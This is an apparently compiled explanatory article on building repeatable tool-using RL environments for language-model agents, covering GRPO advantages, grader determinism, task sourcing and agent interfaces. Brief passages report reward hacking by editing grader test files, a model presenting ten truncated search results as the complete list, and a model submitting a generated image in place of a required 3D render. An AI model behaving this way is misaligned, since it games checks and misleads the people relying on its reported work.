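# Building repeatable tool-using environments for training language-model agents

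## What a training environment for a language-model agent consists of

A language model on its own only produces text. A language-model agent is a model connected to software. Some of its text consists of structured requests, which a program carries out, adding the results to the model's input before the model writes its next request. A training environment is a simulated version of the software the agent would use in real work, such as a copy of a calendar application or a code repository with a command line. The model attempts the same task there many times, a grader scores each attempt, and a training algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This scored trial and error is called reinforcement learning.

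Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build environments, trace the current wave of training environments to o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Laboratories have since moved on to training models on office work, such as updating customer records and building spreadsheets. The scale has grown too. *The ultimate guide to RL environments* (Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 20 general-domain tasks for the Qwen3 model and 20,000 environments running in parallel for its sibling Qwen3-Coder, though a count of tasks is not directly comparable to a count of running copies.

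### One attempt, step by step

Suppose the simulated software is a shared office calendar. It runs on a small database with one table of people and one of events, and the model has three tools: `list_events`, `find_free_time` and `update_event`. The software first loads its starting data, say 40 events over two weeks. The model then receives a goal in ordinary language: "Move Thursday's budget review to the first hour on Friday when Marta and Owen are both free."

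The model first makes a tool call, which consists of a function name and arguments. It calls `list_events` with Thursday's date. Ordinary program code looks up the matching rows and returns five events, each with an identifier, without changing any stored record. The model identifies event 17 as the budget review and calls `find_free_time` for the two people, and the code returns 11:00. The model then calls `update_event` with the number 17 and the new time. The code overwrites one row and returns a confirmation. The model writes a short closing message, which ends the attempt. The grader, a program the model cannot access, then opens the database. The score is 1 if event 17 starts at 11:00 on Friday and the other 39 events are unchanged, and 0 otherwise.

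Frameworks wrap this sequence in very few functions. In OpenEnv, an open-source framework, the training program calls `reset()` to start an attempt, `step()` to submit each action, and `state()` to get the current state. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes using the same calls for both a word-guessing game and a calendar. Each step returns what the agent can see, a numeric reward, and whether the attempt is over. Hugging Face's *Concepts* page for OpenEnv splits that last item into `terminated`, for an attempt that has ended, and `truncated`, for one that was cut short.

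### The parts and their names

The *state* is everything in the environment that can affect what happens next. In the example, it is the rows of both tables and the simulated date. An *action* is one thing the model does to the environment, here a tool call. A *transition* is the change of state that an action causes, and an *observation* is what the model sees afterwards. A *task* consists of one goal, a starting state, and a *grader*, which scores the attempt and can be a program, another model, or a combination of the two.

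*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fits these pieces into the standard formalism, the partially observable Markov decision process. Its core is a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, a condition that a software builder can easily overlook. If the calendar program reads the computer's real clock to work out what "tomorrow" means, the clock is part of the state, whether or not anyone saves it.

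"Partially observable" means that the model sees observations but never the state. It has to act on the history of its own calls and their results, and *ARISE* (2026) represents the agent's input this way, as the task followed by alternating actions and feedback. How much the model has to work out for itself makes a large difference to its success rate. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the data company Turing reported about 90% success in Calendar Gym, a scheduling environment it built, when tasks named the exact calendar identifiers, but about 40% when the same tasks used natural-language descriptions.

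These terms come from much simpler environments. Kolavi and colleagues give the textbook case of CartPole, a simulated cart with a pole balanced on top. Its state is four numbers, the two actions are pushing left and pushing right, and the reward is +1 for every step the pole stays up. An agent that reads email and calls other software has no such compact list of possible situations. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) points out that the implementation is still finite. In its setting, the state is the contents of a few mock databases, which the data loaded at startup completely determines.

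| Term | In the calendar example | Classical counterpart | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | All rows in both tables, plus the simulated date | State | Session, episode state |
| Action | One tool call | Action | Tool invocation |
| Transition | Event 17 gets a new start time | Transition function | Dynamics |
| Observation | The five events that `list_events` returns | Observation | Tool output |
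| Task | The goal, the 40 starting events and the final check | Starting state plus reward function | Prompt, dataset row |
| Grader | The program that compares the final rows | Reward function | Verifier, rubric |
| Attempt | One run from reset to score | Episode | Rollout; its record is a trajectory |
| Model | The agent choosing the calls | Policy | Agent |

The terms "environment" and "task" cause most of the confusion. Barber and Denain note that in classical usage, the environment includes the reward function and the distribution of starting states, and a task is one starting state. People who train language models usually attach the grader to the task instead. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) similarly defines the environment as the fixed laws of the world and a task as a goal set within them, so one environment can support any number of tasks. In practice, a spreadsheet clone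 might have hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has exactly one. It is therefore hard to interpret a claim to have trained on "10,000 environments" without knowing what the speaker counted as an environment.

Classical reinforcement learning places the reward inside the environment because, as Sutton and Barto explain in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. That reason still holds, but in software the separation takes work. If an agent has a command line in the same container as the grader's test files, it can edit the tests, which is one route to reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended work).

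### How scores change the model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training shifts those probabilities. A score of 1 is not enough to determine how far to shift them, because a success on a trivial task gets the same score as a success on a very hard one. The algorithm therefore needs a baseline to compare the score with. PPO, an earlier method, trains a second network to predict the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and the group's average score is the baseline.

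The simplest version computes, for each attempt,

advantage = score − mean score of the group.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the calendar task and two succeed. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failure gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the two successful attempts and lowers it for the six failures. The advantages sum to zero, so the model learns only from the difference between successful and failed attempts. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, and if all eight succeed, every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. In both cases the model learns nothing from the group, and the computer time spent on it is wasted.

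The original GRPO formula also divides by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.43, which turns the figures into +1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) recommends leaving the division out, because dividing gives extra weight to questions the model almost always passes or fails. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that for pass-or-fail scores the standard deviation sets the strength of the GRPO update. This multiplier is √(k(G − k))/G for k successes in G attempts. With eight attempts, it is 0.50 at four successes, 0.43 at two, 0.33 at one, and zero at none or eight.

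When setting task difficulty, it matters most how often a group is unanimous, meaning that its attempts all succeed or all fail. If the true chance of success is p, a group of eight is unanimous with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is 10% for a task the model solves a quarter of the time, but 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. Across a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44%. *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups and samples more until the batch is full, which keeps them from weakening the update but still uses compute on the discarded attempts. Larger groups help with hard tasks. At a 2% success rate, eight attempts are unanimous about 85% of the time and 64 attempts about 27%. This is consistent with the request of several of Barber and Denain's interviewees for at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

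The comparison also has weaknesses that changing the group size cannot fix. When the only score comes at the end, GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the agent first moved the wrong meeting in one of the two successful attempts, then noticed and moved it back, the mistake and the correction both receive +0.75. *CLEANER* (2026) identifies this as a source of noise in tool-using agents, since it reinforces faulty calls along with the corrections.

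The comparison is also fair only if the attempts share a starting point, so *SEARL* (2026) defines its group as attempts at the same task from the same initial state. Meeting this condition quickly becomes demanding to engineer. Kolavi and colleagues point out that a single training step with 64 tasks and eight attempts at each needs 512 copies of the environment at once.

### Other uses of the same environment

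Environments are mainly used for reinforcement learning, but they have two other uses. One is to produce demonstrations. Developers run attempts at a task, keep the successful ones, and train a model to imitate them, a method known as supervised fine-tuning. This needs only one good attempt per task, with no contrast between successes and failures. Barber and Denain report that it is more practical when good attempts are easy to get but there is no reliable grader or too little variation between attempts. One founder told them that laboratories behind the frontier tend to favor it, since large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run and demonstrations are easy to add to an existing training mix.

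The remaining use is benchmarking, where developers run the attempts, report the pass rate (the share of attempts the grader accepts) and leave the model unchanged. An employee of an environment company estimated that requests for reinforcement learning outnumber those for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. A task that the model currently fails on every attempt is useless for group-relative training, but it can still be a good benchmark task if someone has shown that it can be done, because it leaves room for later models to improve.

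### What has to be deterministic

Builders often ask whether an environment is "deterministic", which conflates the environment's responses, the grader's verdict and the model's own sampling. The responses and the verdict should repeat exactly, but the model's sampling must vary for training to work.

Responses are deterministic when the same actions from the same starting state always give the same results. Live services are not deterministic. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) lists calls that time out or hit rate limits, web pages that have changed since the last visit, and users whose replies nobody can predict. Suppose two attempts in the group of eight make identical calls, but one fails because of a random timeout. Training then reinforces the same behaviour in one attempt and discourages it in the other. The mathematics still holds, because the transition function is defined as a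 probability and luck averages out over enough attempts, but eight is a small number to average over.

A deterministic grader gives the same final state the same score every time. A program comparing database rows should do this, but a language model acting as judge may not. Even a program's scores can be affected by failures in the software around it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, OpenEnv maintainer Sergio Paniego was training a model to paint watercolours with code when he found that rendering timeouts were scored as zero, which made a broken renderer look like a bad painting. He changed the grader to return no score in those cases and left the affected attempts out of the group. In the calendar example, scoring a timeout as zero on one of the two successes would lower the mean to 0.125 and give a correct attempt −0.125 instead of +0.75. A deterministic grader can still be wrong,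 because it can repeat the same mistake every time.

The model's sampling is different because it needs to vary across the attempts in a training group. A model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) observes that this step also becomes deterministic if you fix the random-number generator, the weights, the input, the decoding procedure and the numerical details of the hardware and software. Fixing all of these may help with debugging, but doing so across a training group makes its eight attempts identical, so the number of successes is always 0 or 8 and every advantage is zero.

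Sources disagree about whether tool responses should include random errors and other noise during training. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) calls environmental randomness "catastrophic" for agents carrying out multi-step plans, and says that even well-known benchmarks vary between runs. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) deliberately trains agents in noisy environments to make them robust. Lee (2026), in *The Training Grounds*, warns that agents trained only in clean settings fail in production, and cites Step-DeepResearch, a system whose developers inject errors into 5–10% of tool calls during training. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because errors generated from a stored random seed can be replayed exactly, unlike a timeout from a live service. A builder can therefore expose the model to failing tools and still reproduce an attempt.

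### Realism against checkability

All of this pushes a builder towards small, closed, fully recorded worlds, which are unlike real workplaces. In a real office, Owen accepts another meeting while the agent is still searching, the calendar's maker redesigns the interface, and two colleagues might disagree about whether Friday at 11:00 was a considerate choice. Adding any of these features makes attempts harder to repeat or score, but the agent never practises handling the ones left out. Li and colleagues describe real-world environments as expensive, sometimes dangerous to learn in and inherently irreproducible, but grant that hand-built simulations cover a limited range of situations. They find established methods for checking that an environment is correct, but far less research on fidelity, or how closely it matches what it simulates. It is therefore much easier for a builder to show that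 a simulated calendar works as specified than to show that the specification resembles a real job.

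## Choosing real work and turning it into a task that can be checked

How closely a simulated job resembles a real one depends first on how the builder chose the job. Many builders start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists the tasks that make up each job and rates their importance and frequency. Using an outside list helps engineers avoid simulating only the work they happen to know. The builder then samples jobs and software, observes how people do the work, sets fixed inputs, and specifies an outcome that a grader can inspect.

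### Sampling jobs and software

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the occupations for *GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI, by an almost mechanical procedure. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and looked in each for the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. They had GPT-4o label every O\*NET task in an occupation as digital or not, weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency, and counted the occupation as digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total. This gave them 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year, and they commissioned 30 tasks for each.

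Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, did something similar for training environments. They took the categories of web application to imitate from O\*NET and chose within each category using the Anthropic Economic Index, which records what people use Anthropic's models for. They built 94 mock web applications this way and added 16 desktop programs. A sampler then drew tasks from a grid with five dimensions: platform, domain, difficulty, setting (commercial, educational, scientific or personal), and whether the task crosses applications. It favoured the cells with the fewest tasks. No domain could exceed 21% of the data, at least 40% of tasks had to be hard, and at least 35% had to span several applications. The paper also lists a minimum of 1,000 tasks per application, but this cannot have held for all of them, since 32,112 tasks across 110 environments is an average of 292 each.

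The occupational data has less influence on the result than this suggests. O\*NET helps decide which applications to build and supplies broad domain labels, but the tasks inside an application come from a tree of its features. The tree for LibreOffice Calc, a spreadsheet program, has 147 end points, and a typical task is to highlight the cells in a revenue column that fall below the average. An accountant does that occasionally, as a step in a larger task. A dataset sampled this way can represent the software people use fairly well but capture little of the work they do with it. The quotas for hard tasks move the dataset further from ordinary work. This is deliberate, because a model learns nothing from tasks it always passes.

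Some builders reject O\*NET altogether. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, found that even its most detailed list of work activities contains entries such as "Retrieve information from electronic sources", so covering an entry proves very little. They instead used the job categories of Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP or by O\*NET, because they expect AI revenue to concentrate in a few fields. Their benchmark includes chip design and quantitative trading but leaves out government, real estate and insurance. That seems right for somebody training an agent to sell to chip designers, but it doesn't help estimate how much of the economy agents can handle. Usage data is biased toward work people already hand to AI, and Patwardhan and colleagues wanted their selection to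 include fields where adoption is only beginning.

None of these collections covers much of the labour market. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, which builds simulated work environments, estimate total US pay at around $18 trillion a year. If GDPval counts pay in the same way, its occupations account for about a sixth of that total. This is an upper limit on its coverage, because only 30 tasks represent each occupation. The Remote Labor Index includes projects from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, conclude that these benchmarks are useful but do not live up to their names.

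### From a workflow to an outcome

Suppose the sampling has selected bookkeeping, and the builder picks the month-end close, the routine a company uses to finalize its records for the month. The builder now needs to know how people actually do it. Existing projects have gathered this kind of information in different ways. Mazeika and colleagues bought finished projects from freelancers, for $41 on average, along with the client's brief and the input files. They collected 550 and kept 240 after review. Patwardhan and colleagues hired professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks from their own work, and each task went through about five human reviews. CUA-Gym's software agents read documentation and researched usage on the web, which costs far less but is the furthest of the three from the work itself.

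Fixing the inputs means deciding what the agent will find. In this example, the bank statement for March ends at $84,310 and the company's own ledger at $83,060. The builder plants three causes for the gap: an unrecorded customer payment of $1,400, an unrecorded bank fee of $30, and an outgoing payment of $330 entered as $210. With the corrections, the ledger comes to 83,060 + 1,400 − 30 − 120 = 84,310. The starting data includes the receipts that confirm each correction.

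A good grader checks that the three specific corrections were made, the month is locked, and every other entry is unchanged. Checking only that the two balances agree would be easier, but a single invented entry of $1,250 would pass.

Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* gives a simpler case. "Buy a shirt" is a poor task because it is vague, and "Buy the cheapest blue cotton shirt available in size M" is better. In a simulated shop with 300 shirts, any purchase would satisfy the vague goal, so nearly every attempt would pass and the task would be useless for training. For the more specific goal, the grader can filter the product table by colour, fabric and size, then select the lowest price. If the builder has made sure there is no tie, only one of the 300 shirts is correct, and the agent has to search, filter and compare prices across several pages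 to find it.

Few customers just want the cheapest shirt that matches three database fields. They also care whether it fits and whether the shop accepts returns, and they might be happy with a different colour. Often the best response to "buy a shirt" is to ask a question or look up what the person bought last time. An agent that trains only on fully specified goals gets no reward for either.

### What the accounts task leaves out

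The month-end task has the same problem in several places, starting with its instructions. A finance director is likely to write "can you get March closed by Thursday?" and leave the bookkeeper to work out the rest. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of less detailed instructions by cutting their prompts to 42% of the original length on average, removing hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Experts rated GPT-5's work lower on the shortened prompts, and the model struggled to infer the missing context.

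An agent doing the simulated close doesn't have to track down missing documents, because every receipt is already in the folder. In an office, a receipt might be in the inbox of somebody on holiday, or a supplier might not have sent its invoice yet. Mazeika and colleagues went back to freelancers for missing materials when a project was incomplete, so a person had already collected them before an agent saw the project.

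Builders can restore some of the mess of real work without making the task harder to grade. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), from the company Surge AI, describes a simulated support desk for a retailer of computer parts. Its data includes incomplete records and conflicting timestamps, and its search tool returns at most ten results, with no notice when there are more. When a task required all of a product's November orders, GPT-5.2 received ten, reaching back only to 18 November, and reported them as the complete list. The right answer is still a definite list, so a grader can check it as easily as if the search had no limit.

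Interaction with other people is harder to put back into a task. A bookkeeper closing the books may need to ask the warehouse whether a delivery arrived, or may be interrupted by a director who wants a cash forecast for the bank by noon. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that need a team or contact with the client, and GDPval leaves out communication between individuals. Brand and Burnham note that both benchmarks, along with APEX-Agents from the data company Mercor, give the agent one fixed prompt and grade one set of outputs. When Barnett and colleagues announced Mechanize in April 2025, they promised environments with unclear criteria for success, coordination with others, and changes of priority after interruptions. The benchmarks of the following year still largely lacked these features.

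Some mistakes only show up later. If the bookkeeper misjudges what the company owes for a March delivery, nobody may notice until the invoice arrives in May or an auditor finds the error in the autumn. An attempt that ends in March cannot include either event. Mazeika and colleagues excluded search-engine optimisation because its results take time to appear. A win rate also doesn't show how bad a failure was, since it counts a catastrophic failure the same as a report that was usable but a bit thin. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing work in GDPval rated about 3% of it catastrophic, a label that covered things like a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

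The remaining decisions are matters of taste, such as how much to tell the board about a jump in travel costs or whether a $40 discrepancy is worth investigating. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed list of criteria, or rubric, for each project, but found that work could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards. They switched to asking whether a reasonable client would accept the work. Their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because the best agent passed only 2.5% of projects. Two people who each passed 2.5% at random would agree about 95% of the time. When evaluators compared two AI deliverables with each other, they agreed 57% of the time, against 33% by chance. GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

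### Four benchmarks compared

The scores below measure different things. GDPval's 74% is the share of comparisons in which experts rated the model's work at least as good as a professional's, while APEX-Agents' 30% comes from a language model checking answers against a rubric.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | TheAgentCompany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 240 (10 public) | 480 (all public) | 175 |
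| Origin of tasks | Professionals in 44 occupations, drawing on their own work | Mostly past freelance projects | Investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers | A simulated software company |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 28.9 hours | 2 hours | – |
| Grading | Experts compare the output with a professional's | Evaluators judge whether a client would accept it | A language model applies a rubric | Checkpoints within each task |
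| Newest score found | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) | 30% (February 2026) | 24% (2024) |

Human completion times vary widely around these averages. Half of GDPval's tasks take four hours or less, while the longest takes 605, and the median for the Remote Labor Index is 11.5 hours. Models do worse on GDPval as tasks get longer, but on the Remote Labor Index the pass rate stays flat or rises slightly with the hours a professional needed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026). Models still can't transcribe music, which a trained person does quickly, yet they can finish in minutes some digital art or coding projects that would take a person hours. A builder who uses human hours to set difficulty could therefore misjudge it badly outside text and code.

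Of the four, GDPval is the one on which models are closest to the maximum score. The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties), and developers have released several stronger generations since. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 30% on APEX-Agents by the same month. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the four, but the agent works among many irrelevant files, including duplicates and half-finished projects for other clients. About 90% of the tasks end in a written answer, which is well suited to grading with a rubric of facts.

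Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen fastest. The best score was 2.5% when the benchmark came out in October 2025 and about 4% in February 2026, and in July Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* both give 16.1%, a difference of less than one project in 240. A better set-up probably accounts for part of the rise. The first evaluations stopped agents after an hour. In July each agent had up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. But Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after an earlier round of improvements to the set-up, so these changes are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

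TheAgentCompany comes closest to including colleagues. According to Mehta et al., its agents browse the web, write code and communicate with simulated coworkers inside one software company. Its 24% score comes from the original 2024 paper, which tested models that are now several generations old, so it is of little use for judging current agents.

A more recent test avoided most of the simplifications by using an organisation's own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its staff, and that none met the standard it sets for employees. This is one small research organisation with particular habits. Still, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index of general capability, so a high benchmark score clearly did not guarantee that a model could do that office's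 work to the required standard.

### Enterprise workflows and the pull of easy grading

Much of the recent growth in training environments is in office work, known in the industry as enterprise workflows, such as filing an expense report or making slides from a brief. One founder told Barber and Denain in early 2026 that laboratories care most about "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and that these workflows fit both criteria perfectly. Companies already pay people to do them, and the result usually ends up as rows in a database, which a program can compare with the expected rows. Mathematics also has checkable answers, but another founder said that skill at it transfers less well to other abilities.

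The founder sells environments, so the prediction of explosive growth in them should be discounted somewhat. But later products are consistent with it. OpenAI's September 2026 *GPT-6 Astra* announcement advertises filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar. The boom has also produced a lot of bad environments. A researcher at one laboratory complained to Barber and Denain that everyone gets an AI to throw together a buggy copy of a website, which is useless for training.

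Builders may settle for work that is easy to measure and assume that it is valuable. The Remote Labor Index's published criteria give some idea of how strong this filter can be. The index excluded 21 of Upwork's 64 categories before collecting anything. Some involved physical work, while others needed a client, a teammate, or time before anyone could judge the result. Which work is easy to grade also depends partly on the grader a builder already has. The index excluded back-end development because its evaluators view everything in a web browser, although automated tests can check that kind of programming better than almost any other work on the list.

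Mazeika and colleagues included animation, architecture and product design, which are hard to grade, and paid people to judge the work. That is affordable for a benchmark of 240 projects but much harder to afford for training. Each judgement took their evaluators 11.4 minutes on average, so judging the 512 attempts in Kolavi and colleagues' example of a single training step would take about 97 hours. GDPval's comparisons took more than an hour each.

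Replacing human evaluators with a model has not solved this yet. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 18.8% from the judge and 8.3% from humans. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a picture from an image generator instead of a render of its 3D model. To catch that, a judge has to open the 3D model file in the right program and look at the geometry.

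The worry seems justified for training environments, but less so for benchmarks. Benchmark makers can pay people to judge the parts that are hard to check automatically, while a training team mostly has to leave those parts out. Decisions about difficulty also distort the selection of tasks, because they have little to do with how people spend their working time. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do much of it. APEX-Agents used language models to make tasks harder, with an unclear effect on how typical the tasks are.

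### When requests become the bottleneck

The CUA-Gym team first tried making tasks by hand. Wang (2026), in *We Spent a Year Building Verifiable Training Tasks for GUI Agents*, reports that experts with PhD-level training produced three to five verified tasks per working day. At four a day, one person would have needed about 8,000 working days, or 32 years, to make the 32,112 tasks in the final dataset. Nearly all of these experts used a coding agent to draft the grader, run it and fix what failed. The team decided to run that loop without a person.

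Once it worked, the slow part was creating the requests and the data they depend on. In one of the team's examples, the agent has to email every client listed on a Notion page, using a template from Gmail and attaching each client's transactions from a spreadsheet. The request takes a minute to write, but the Notion page needs ten clients with email addresses, the Sent folder needs a suitable template, and the spreadsheet needs two years of transactions for those clients. The data must be consistent and look as though a business had produced it. Wang found that generating this context along with a realistic request was much harder than getting the grader right, and made more difference. Tutorials, online forums and prepared files helped. Producing long, difficult requests that resemble real computer use remains an unsolved problem.

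Amazon AGI Lab similarly says that task design matters more than the number of tasks. Both reports are based on developers' experience. Wang and colleagues ran experiments that varied the number of tasks and the number of environments, but they didn't vary the quality of the requests while holding those numbers fixed. Nobody can yet say how large the effect of request quality is.

The accounts example suggests why they are probably right. A programmer could write its grader in an afternoon from the three corrections, but it takes someone who has done the job to know which errors bookkeepers make, what a year of believable invoices looks like and how a finance director would phrase the request. One founder similarly told Barber and Denain that, when hiring people to write tasks, knowledge of the field and skill at prompting count for more than a background in machine learning.

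## Choosing how the agent acts and where its actions run

Even with a goal, starting data and a grader, a month-end task still has to give the model a way to act on the ledger. The builder could let the model call a function that posts a correction, type at a command line, use the accounting software's web pages, or operate a whole computer with the software open on its screen. The builder also has to decide where these actions run, because software under a model's control must stay separate from the training program, from other attempts and usually from the internet.

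### One change of address, four ways

Suppose customer 2041 has moved and the agent has to record her new address.

| Interface | What the model sees | What the model sends |
|---|---|---|
| Structured tool calls | A list of functions and their arguments, then the customer's record as text | `update_customer(id=2041, address="18 Mill Lane")` |
| Code or shell commands | Whatever each command prints | `curl -X PATCH $CRM/customers/2041 -d '{"address":"18 Mill Lane"}'` |
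| Browser, through page structure | A text outline of the page, including `textbox "Address" [e31]` and `button "Save" [e40]` | `fill(e31, "18 Mill Lane")`, then `click(e40)` |
| Desktop, through screenshots | A picture of the screen | `click(612, 388)`, Ctrl+A, `type("18 Mill Lane")`, `click(904, 701)` |

All four can act on the same application and database, so one grader works for all of them. It checks that row 2041 holds the new address and that no other row has changed. The action log is a worse basis for grading because, while a call to `update_customer` plainly changes a record, a click at (904, 701) might save the form or open a menu. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) left browser agents out of an audit of unrequested changes for this reason.

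### What tools, commands and browsers cost

Bechard and colleagues, most of whom work at the software company ServiceNow, compared the first three interfaces on the same 729 tasks. The tasks covered IT support in ServiceNow's own product, software projects in GitLab, and accounting and stock in ERPNext. The browser agents worked mainly from page structure, though they could also take screenshots. A further test gave the model a single general tool that could send any request to the application's API, the interface an application offers to other programs. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

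| Interface | Tasks completed | Calls per task | Seconds per task | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made structured tools | 32.9% | 4.6 | 26 | $0.51 |
| Terminal | 72.7% | 10.8 | 53 | $0.56 |
| Browser | 72.2% | 20.2 | 123 | $3.29 |
| One general API tool | 73.5% | – | – | $0.15 |

Agents averaged about 5.7 seconds per call with the structured tools, 4.9 with the terminal and 6.1 with the browser. The browser agent is slower mainly because it needs more calls, and it costs more partly because each call can return a long description of a page. On tasks that create a record through a form, which are the most similar to a change of address, browser agents used 513,000 tokens per task, tool agents 59,000 and terminal agents 42,000, averaged over four models.

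Structured tools did poorly because of the particular tools tested. The team used existing open-source servers, unmodified, that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for publishing functions that a model can call. The ServiceNow server offered 83 tools, but none for ordering from the catalogue or reading a dashboard, and missing tools like these made 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks impossible. The tools that did exist often left out fields that the task required. ERPNext's server had only seven tools, but these could read and write any kind of record, and the agent completed 55.6% of tasks there, compared with 11.5% on ServiceNow. The general API tool then removed nearly all of the remaining gap.

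If a task needs a tool the agent doesn't have, every attempt fails and the task is useless for training. A builder who writes narrow tools therefore has to check that they cover everything each task needs, down to individual fields.

Structured tools still suit jobs where the employer wants to limit what an agent can do, such as a support agent who may change an address but not a price. Their arguments are easy to validate and log. Commands suit programming, data analysis and bulk changes, because one short script can update hundreds of customer records in a single call. It is hard to say in general which uses fewer tokens. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) gave models the same capabilities through MCP and through a command line, and found that the option using fewer tokens varied by task, even for one model. In a text-based household game, Qwen3-14B made 57.1 calls per task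 through MCP and 46.9 through the command line. In another setting, MCP reduced the calls from 14.2 to 9.6.

An agent needs a browser when it has to change something that exists only in the browser session or on the page. For example, ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, but this feature depends on browser cookies. The terminal agents found what looked like the right API address and got a success response, but nothing happened. They failed all ten tasks of this kind with every model, while browser agents completed 95%. Drag-and-drop workflow editors also require a browser because ServiceNow's public API has no equivalent.

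Browser environments can also use live websites. This avoids building a copy but gives up repeatability. As *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) notes, a shop's home page may show different products on each visit, so the same clicks can lead to different pages. WebGym's agents work from screenshots of live sites. The system collected 1,800 attempts in 30 minutes with 128 CPUs and 24 GPUs. At that rate, the 512 attempts in one training step would take about eight and a half minutes.

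### When the agent needs the whole screen

Browsers provide the structure of a page, and desktop programs can provide something similar called an accessibility tree, which lists a window's controls for screen readers. But *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of tasks across several platforms, uses screenshots by default because these trees can be incomplete or missing. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that including the tree with a screenshot could add thousands of tokens per step, and that generating the tree slowed the agent down, especially in office programs with many controls.

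A screenshot takes up roughly 2,000 tokens, according to *Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026). Models usually receive the last few screenshots again at every step, so the tokens add up. If the change of address takes eight steps and each request includes up to four screenshots, the model processes 1 + 2 + 3 + (5 × 4) = 26 images, or about 52,000 tokens. On the 309 desktop tasks that Fan and colleagues used, an 8-billion-parameter model working only from screenshots processed about 313,000 input tokens per task.

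*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard systems take two to three seconds from an action to the next screenshot, which adds up to 16 to 24 seconds for the eight-step example, not counting the model's own computation. The team built a system that cut the delay to 2–28 milliseconds, but found that it could make agents slower overall because a very fast screenshot can miss the effect of the action. In one attempt, the agent opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot without it, and saw the window only in the next screenshot, which it requested 5.8 seconds later. A builder should wait for the screen to settle before capturing it. The team also found errors in widely used mouse and keyboard tools by having a test application record the input it received. Without a check like that, a failed attempt might be due to those tools rather than the agent.

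Current models handle short desktop tasks well. On OSWorld, a standard benchmark of such tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% at its lowest reasoning setting and took about 90 seconds per task. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, it scored 75.0% at a high reasoning setting, and each task took about 15 minutes and cost $7.39.

Some jobs can't be done through tool calls. One founder told Barber and Denain about business-management software with no back end that an agent could call. The available tools could not do about a quarter of Fan and colleagues' tasks, including recolouring slides and some heavy work inside web pages.

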